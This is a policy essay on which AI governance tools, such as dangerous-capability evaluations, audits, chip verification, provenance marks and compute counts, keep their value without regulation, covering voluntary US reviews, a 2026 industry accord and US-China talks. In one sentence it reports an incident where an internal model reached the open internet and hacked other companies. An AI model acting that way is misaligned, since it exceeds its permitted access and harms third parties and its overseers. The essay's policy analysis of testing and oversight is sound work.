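Chip controls could give a government power over everyone who needs advanced computing. If a chip ran only with a valid licence, whoever issued licences could refuse one to a political opponent, or threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Even a system that only kept records could expose what a company, university or newspaper was working on.

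There is little direct evidence, because licensing of this kind is still a proposal. Casado compares it to attempts to add backdoors to phones and encryption, which he says have always failed and might even weaken security. The comparison is persuasive for remote shutdown, because a criminal might take over a mechanism meant for the government. It is much weaker for a timed location check, which gives nobody access to the chip. Casado does think export restrictions on chips have had limited but probably positive results.

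Expensive tests could also strengthen the largest AI companies. *Position* warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules can create barriers to entry that favour established firms. If a rule required every developer to pay for the larger uplift trial described earlier, at about $2.8 million, it would add less than 3% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 56% to the cost of a $5 million one.

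Cheaper tests, public funding or an exemption for small firms would reduce this advantage. The EU has used exemptions. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the new law extends some relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. The law also softens a duty to train staff about AI, partly because the duty burdened smaller businesses. But a small developer can also make a dangerous model, so exemptions work better for paperwork than for tests of severe risks.

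### Giving the government a hammer

Some libertarians worry about a government having the ability to regulate, even before it uses that ability. Bullock says they might see his programme as "giving the government a hammer and promising that agencies will not start hallucinating nails". He admits that he can't rule out abuse, but replies that public demand for regulation may surge anyway, and companies might then prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly.

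Inaccurate tests make this worry more serious. When dangerous models are rare, most alarms can be false, and an agency that trusted the test would treat every false alarm as a reason to intervene. Political control of the agency matters too. A reader of Bullock's essay objected that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often acted as the country's technology regulator.

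Casper and his co-authors answer a similar objection, that reporting duties are a slippery slope to overregulation. They argue that information doesn't force anyone to make a rule, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from learning about the products it uses. This is a good defence of incident reports and safety tests, but it doesn't apply to a chip with a remote off switch, which gives officials both information and the power to act.

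### Helping developers build stronger models

Tests designed for governance can also help developers make AI more capable. A developer can try several training methods and keep the one that produces the best score on a benchmark. Casper and his co-authors say that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, already guides progress in this way. If a program can grade the answers, a developer can also train a model on similar tasks with reinforcement learning. Elicitation helps developers even more directly, because the tools and written reasoning that improve a model's score on a cybersecurity test may also make it a better product.

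In the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant suggested in reply that leading AI companies already have internal benchmarks, so public ones mainly tell everyone else how fast AI is improving. That is plausible for the largest developers, but smaller ones may still benefit from public benchmarks.

The size of the problem depends on the tool. A test of whether AI can carry out AI research gives developers a commercially valuable target. They would gain much less capability from a test for deception, and hardly any from a compute count or a watermark detector. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive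 to share. Testers can publish their scores and keep those methods private, but outsiders then can't check whether the elicitation was good enough, which makes false reassurance more likely.

### Safeguards and which ones people have tried

Several design choices could reduce these harms, though some exist only as proposals.

| Design choice | Harm it could reduce | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
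| Open specifications and code | Hidden functions; dependence on one company | C2PA, Inspect and Petri are in use; open security processors for AI chips are still a proposal |
| Fixed start dates | Endless delay while tools improve | The EU adopted them for high-risk AI, but the first date is in December 2027 |
| Expiry dates for tests | Outdated metrics | Still a proposal for major evaluation frameworks |
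| Independent funding and ownership | Friendly audits and biased tests | The UK government funds AISI; Anthropic gave Petri to a nonprofit |
| Narrow functions | Surveillance and coercion | Developers have built prototype location checks that need no off switch |

Trying a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. Public funding makes a testing institute less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on politicians, who can cut its budget. Disclosure is a cheaper protection against bias. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that researchers use a 13-item checklist to report which model they tested, when and how, and want journals and funders to require the checklist.

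Hardware built for a narrow function may not stay limited to it if the manufacturer can add others through a software update. Leaving the off switch out of the hardware would be safer than promising not to use it. For functions that need updates, Petrie and colleagues propose that several governments approve each change. This would make secret additions harder, but it has not been tested.

Expiry dates can also create an opportunity for delay. If a duty lapses when its test expires, opponents can end the duty by blocking the test's renewal. A law could avoid this by keeping the duty in force and requiring an agency to replace the test by a fixed date.

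## Which tools keep their value if no regulator uses them?

A test's expiry date matters only once a rule depends on the test, and there may never be such a rule. The break-even formula accounts for this with V, the tool's value to everyone except a regulator. A tool with a high V is worth building whatever happens in politics, but one with a V near zero has little use unless a particular law or treaty comes to rely on it.

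If no regulator uses a tool, its value depends on who makes the decisions about AI instead. Regulation may just come late, in which case a tool has to last until then or be easy to renew. If test tasks stay useful for about 14 months, testers would have to replace them four times during a five-year wait for a law. Delay harms chip registration in a different way, because factories keep making chips that nobody has recorded.

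Private bodies may govern in place of the state. An industry association can expel a member, a cloud company can cut off a customer, and a hospital can refuse to buy a product. These bodies need evidence as much as an official does, but they have power only over people who want to deal with them. Courts may also do some of the governing by making companies pay for harm, and insurers by charging them for the risk of it. If nobody governs at all, a tool's only value is its usefulness to the person who runs it.

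### Testing without a duty

Developers were testing models for dangerous capabilities before any of the frontier laws applied. In spring 2025, before the EU's evaluation duty took effect, the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That July, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Both companies had their own reasons to test, since a model that helps an attacker can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and the tests cost very little compared with training.

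Governments have also obtained access by agreement. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed agreements that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has made with frontier developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Such agreements can give the centre access to models before and after release, and can waive the developer's terms of service so that staff may try to break the model's safeguards without breaching a contract. The testers share their results confidentially, and the developer can use them to improve its safeguards.

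The centre probably gives developers access to expertise they couldn't easily hire, from people who know how real weapons programmes work. It chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency and the departments responsible for energy, defence and homeland security. Under separate research agreements, the centre also gets access to private benchmarks and can share its improved versions of them. Its partners include METR, Scale AI and RAND.

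In June 2026 President Trump widened this arrangement with an order creating a voluntary review, which asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). He had revoked President Biden's mandatory reporting 17 months earlier, on his first day in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). By August the White House had settled how it would test models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

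So there is real demand for dangerous-capability evaluations even when the law doesn't require them. But companies may cooperate partly because they hope to avoid a legal requirement. A developer that refused the voluntary review would give Congress a good argument for making it compulsory. If the threat of compulsory review disappeared for good, some of the cooperation might too, so today's voluntary testing probably overstates how much would continue if nobody governed AI.

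### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
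2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compared the accord with the committee's own agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official argued that the accord falls well short of that standard because its signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is slightly firmer, because the signatories end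 by saying that each company is "committed to doing this". But a company faces no penalty for breaking the promise and needn't publish its audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

The accord led to a meeting on 3 December between the administration and the companies to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards, and they "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

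This timetable is tight for auditing. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day has a month before its board committee meets, and even the shallowest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes a few weeks to a few months. Six large companies also need auditors at the same time, and qualified people are scarce. The first board reviews will therefore probably rely on the companies' own reports or on quick tests with ready-made software. An auditor who can start with Petri or Inspect on the first day will get much further than one who has to write new tests.

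The accord thus gives audit tools a market at least a year before Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028. But it shares a weakness with the EU's evaluation duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies have promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Until they do, a satisfactory audit could mean something different at each company. Better tools could make the accord easier to verify and monitor, but enforcing it would still require a law or a contract with penalties.

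### What buyers ask for

A government can also influence AI through its own purchases. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* explains that language models sold to federal agencies must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Suppliers need a way to measure these qualities to show compliance, so the government has created demand for evaluations without regulating other models. It could also require a dangerous-capability test before buying a model.

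But the buyer decides what to measure. Measuring political neutrality does little to show whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and the next administration may choose different conditions. A developer can also turn down the contract and sell the same model to other customers.

Banks have a more direct interest in knowing how dangerous AI models are. PYMNTS reports that AI models broke into organisations' systems during tests last summer, and that some of those organisations never noticed. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against attacks that use AI. This is regulation of banks rather than AI developers. A bank that has to plan for such attacks has good reason to want reliable measurements of what the newest models can do, including models it will never buy.

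These measurements are useful to defenders even when some developers refuse to take part and nobody compels them to. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. If testers find that a leading American model can break into a common kind of network, companies have roughly eight months to fix their systems before less restricted models can do the same.

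### Insurers and courts

An insurer needs to know how likely a system is to cause losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for faulty AI systems through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the cover applies if the system later performs worse than expected. The test result becomes the baseline for the contract, so both sides have a reason to make it accurate.

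Most such policies concern ordinary business losses, and liability works badly for catastrophes because nobody can collect more than the company owns. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A testing programme that halved the risk would save society $500 million and the company $50 million, so the company wouldn't buy it if it cost $80 million.

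An insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion would have even less incentive, because its expected payout is $10 million and the programme would save it $5 million. Courts and insurers can therefore support a market for tests of reliability and everyday harm, but they can't be expected to support adequate tests of the gravest risks.

Courts also need to establish what a company did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot because the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the tribunal's reasoning gives companies a motive to test their systems and keep the records, though also a reason not to write down the dangers they find.

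Judges also need help with fake evidence. NIST's presentation describes a project called Guardians of Forensic Evidence, which responds to a lack of standard guidelines for examining deepfakes and limited trust in existing detection tools. NIST planned to release a first kit of tools, data and benchmarks in September 2026, aiming to make examiners' methods and tools reliable enough for court. Courts have to decide whether recordings are genuine even if Congress doesn't regulate AI. They also have specialists, time and other evidence, so an uncertain classifier is much more useful there than on a social media platform.

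### Proving that a photograph is real

Companies adopted provenance tools before the law required them. Leica put Content Credentials in a camera in 2023, more than four years before California's requirement for cameras takes effect. TikTok announced in 2024 that it would read Content Credentials to label AI-made uploads. Google was using SynthID on a large scale well before the EU required marking.

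Some uses of provenance records depend on wide adoption more than others. A news agency that signs its photographs can prove to an editor that a picture is its own and that nobody has altered it since, even if the editor is the only other person with software that reads the record. Somebody who wants to recognise AI-made pictures needs nearly every generator to add a record and nearly every platform to keep it. If 60% of AI-made pictures carry a record and the record survives half the time, only 30% of them reach the viewer with one. Raising both figures to 90% increases the share to 81%.

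Tools still need maintenance when only private companies use them. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign a picture that the camera hadn't taken. Nikon had its reputation to protect and acted without a regulator. A company that makes cheap, anonymous image generators has less to lose and may see no reason to mark its pictures.

### Chips that protect their customers

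Trusted execution environments already have paying customers. A hospital that rents computing power may want assurance that the cloud company's staff can't read patients' records. Apple uses related techniques for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends the data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. A single customer and provider can use this technology without a law requiring it.

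This commercial value covers only part of what governance would need, because a treaty would also require protection that the chips' owner can't break. The Institute for Progress wants a more robust version of Nvidia's existing technology for this purpose. If cloud customers spend more on security, that should help with the software and basic design, but they have little reason to pay for expensive defences against the chips' owner.

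The Institute considers most verification technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. The hardware is also expensive. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes tens of millions.

Such a tool might have one private use. Suppose two AI companies could each leave dangerous virology data out of training, at a cost of $20 million each in lost sales. Each company that does so lowers the risk of an incident that would damage the whole industry, and that reduction is worth $15 million to each of the two. A company acting alone gains $15 million and loses $20 million, so it doesn't act. If both act, each gains $30 million and loses $20 million.

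Each company would therefore agree if it could be sure the other was keeping its promise. A way to check the training data without revealing it would be worth up to $10 million to each of them, with no regulator involved. The Institute proposes this kind of use and gives the virology data as its example. But the companies would first have to want the agreement, and a third company that stayed out would benefit from the lower risk without paying for it.

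### How voluntary is G42's framework?

In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced plans to build an "assurance framework" for its American chips. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, described the framework to Congress as a voluntary pilot. It would use cryptographic tracking and checks on the chips' users, and would give American officials a shared view of whether anyone was gaining improper access to G42's clusters.

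G42 isn't legally obliged to build this framework, but it needs the US government's approval to buy Nvidia's most powerful chips. It had received approval, and presumably wants to keep getting it. The framework is therefore evidence that companies will accept chip tracking as a condition of supply, but it doesn't show much about what they would pay for it otherwise. The same goes for Nvidia's new requirement for overseas cloud providers, which is part of how Nvidia complies with export controls, a form of regulation. The US government tightened these controls again in November to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes.

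An owner that tracks its chips for its own purposes would be better evidence that location tracking has value without a regulator, and Alphabet reportedly does this already. A company with billions of dollars of small, expensive, easily resold equipment has an ordinary interest in knowing where it is, and might get cheaper theft insurance if it can show that it tracks the equipment. Those reasons would justify a basic location check, but not sharing the results with a foreign government.

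### Test methods as diplomacy

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks without a treaty. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system later that month. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

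Progress has been slow. In mid-November, VOA (2026) cited Reuters' reporting that the alert system wasn't yet working and that the two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese government said both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

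Test methods suit this kind of diplomacy because a government can share a protocol without giving access to a model. China could learn how American testers choose a token budget, use the method on its own models, and keep the results to itself. Both countries would benefit if the method helped either of them catch a dangerous model before release. The exchange would be limited, since neither government will want to teach the other how to get the best performance out of a model built for hacking.

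The promise about military decisions is much harder to support with tools. A signed record from a chip could show that a particular program ran, but not whether an officer thought about its recommendation before approving a strike. A government would also be unlikely to let its rival collect such records from its weapons. Hardware verification for treaties has no user until two governments want a specific promise checked and agree to let each other check it, and neither condition holds yet.

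### What a compute count is for

Even if no law requires it, a developer counts computation to decide how many chips to reserve and whether a larger training run is likely to be worth the money. But it can use its own definitions for this. It doesn't need a standard rule on whether to include discarded runs or a teacher model's training, because that only matters when the total triggers an obligation.

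Outsiders find the figures useful for other reasons. Epoch AI's estimates of how fast training compute is growing help investors and governments predict the next models. The Institute for Progress would like companies to publish how they divide their computing power among training, research and serving customers, which would help show whether AI research is speeding itself up. Rough estimates are often good enough for such work, though a legal threshold needs more precision. But the work depends on companies releasing the figures, and they have become less willing to do so. OpenAI published detailed information on how it built and trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computation and data affect performance. The Institute now finds that companies disclose most such information only partly or not at all.

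### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Does it help its user directly? | Does it work if only some take part? | Does it need a power to compel? | How fast does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes: developers use them before release, and defenders learn what to prepare for | Yes: a result for one leading model also warns of what others will soon do | Only to test models whose developers refuse | Tasks within a year or two; protocols and trained staff last longer |
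| Audit and interpretability tools | Yes for finding faults; a full audit mostly helps outsiders | Yes, for the companies that take part | Often, to get deep access and to publish bad results | Behavioural tests quickly; methods of checking records slowly |
| Standardised compute counting | Little: a developer can budget with its own definitions | Partly: researchers can estimate trends from incomplete data | Yes, to set off a duty or obtain withheld figures | The arithmetic slowly; a threshold within a few years |
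| Commercial trusted execution environments | Yes: they protect customers' data | Yes: one customer and one provider are enough | No | With new chips and newly discovered attacks |
| Treaty-grade hardware | No, unless the user has somebody to convince | Only among parties to an agreement, and hidden chips remain a problem | It needs each party's consent, and intelligence work to find undeclared chips | Slowly, but flaws also stay in installed chips for years |
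| Provenance tools | Yes for proving where one's own content came from | Yes for that purpose; poorly for recognising AI-made content | Yes, for reluctant generators and platforms | Signature standards slowly; watermarks whenever removal methods improve |

The table supports about half of what one might expect, which is that evaluations and audit tools are useful but short-lived, compute counts are nearly worthless without a threshold, advanced hardware depends on a counterpart, and provenance depends on wide adoption. Evaluations last longer than their tasks do, because a team that has built three sets of tasks can build a fourth more quickly. Audits are less useful to the company that pays for them than the audit software is, since many companies would gladly find their own faults without disclosing them.

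The families are also too broad to judge as units, so a funder can't get a sensible answer about whether "hardware governance" or "provenance" is worth supporting without regulation. Hardware verification includes both the product a hospital already rents and a sealed chip whose design is unfinished. Signing and watermark detection have much the same customers but behave quite differently when adoption is low.

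### What disappears without compulsion

When testing is voluntary, the parties involved choose what to disclose. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of the federal reviews or say who took part, and that the framework was still confidential in September. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework.

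Secrecy about which models took a test helps companies hide failures. Suppose that four of ten models are dangerous and that companies publish only good results. If everybody knows that all ten models took an accurate test, six companies announce that they passed, and customers can infer that the other four failed. Now suppose that only five models took it, two of them dangerous, and customers don't know which five. Three companies announce a pass. The other seven models are the two that failed and five untested ones, two of which are dangerous. Each of the seven therefore has a 57% chance of being dangerous, and customers can't tell which three are harmless.

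A government could fix much of this by publishing a list of the models it has reviewed, without requiring any tests. It would still need to require companies to report incidents. The Institute for Progress notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

Companies can also withdraw a commitment when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept testing its models but no longer promised to stop after a bad result regardless of what its rivals did.

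Anthropic's reasoning is defensible. A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that may take less care, and the world may be no safer. But every company can reason the same way, so a measurement tool can't replace a rule that applies to all of them. Cheaper tests make it less expensive to find a danger, but most of the cost of a pause is lost business, which no test can reduce.

Finally, voluntary schemes don't bind developers who don't join. All six signatories of the accord are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), and foreign developers and smaller American ones can ignore it. This could change, since the signatories accept that it may later "make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law. The administration's new task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI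 Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026), so its advice could come in early February, just after the first board reviews.

### A second test: five low-regret criteria

The Institute for Progress offers another way to choose what to build now. It is concerned with AI systems that take over AI research, and isn't sure how serious the risks are or whether slowing the work would be worth the cost. It therefore looks for policies that nobody would much regret if the fears proved wrong. In Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises the Institute's report, a good policy should:

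- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The criterion about costs and benefits is nearly the same as requiring a high V, but the other criteria can change the ranking. Dangerous-capability evaluations do well on nearly all five because testers can focus on severe harms and the results are useful for defence. The Institute wants Congress to give the federal testing centre at least $84 million a year, which is about eight times the centre's reported budget but still small compared with the cost of the models it tests.

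Voluntary outside audits do poorly on the criterion about cautious companies. A company that invites auditors in pays their fees, risks exposing its secrets and may release its model later, while a careless rival does none of this. A legal duty would spread the burden evenly, so in this case a criterion meant to guard against bad regulation counts in favour of regulating. Even without a law, better audit tools help by reducing the burden on companies that volunteer.

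Chip proposals that look similar can differ in their danger of misuse. Requiring a government licence before a chip can start would create a new authority that could be misused even if the technology worked perfectly, whereas a location check that an owner runs for its own purposes would not. Recording how much compute a model uses is harmless, but a threshold based on compute catches many models that pose no serious danger.

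Provenance tools fail the criterion about serious and irreversible harm, since most of the fraud and confusion they address is neither. This is a weakness of the criteria more than of the tools, because the Institute wrote the criteria for automated AI research. They are irrelevant to a newspaper that wants to authenticate its photographs.

Hardware good enough to verify a treaty is the hardest of these tools to justify if no regulator uses it. The Institute recommends a large programme to develop it, including test clusters, research grants and a fully verifiable data centre. It argues that without such technology, governments that wanted an agreement would have to fall back on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. A country that only needs to enforce its own laws may already be able to do so by threatening legal action. The programme is therefore useful mostly if rival governments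 want a deal, so it is hard to claim that the programme would be worthwhile even if the risks prove unlikely.

Its best answer is to limit what funders can lose. For problems with a clear definition of success, such as recognising a chip's workload from its power use, the Institute suggests prizes, which funders pay only if somebody solves the problem. Teams bear the cost of failed attempts, so this works best for problems that need little equipment. For the rest, it proposes giving competing teams small clusters and rewarding those who break a mock agreement without getting caught. Even if no treaty ever follows, the participants will have learned how to attack and defend AI data centres, a skill that data centre owners already pay for.
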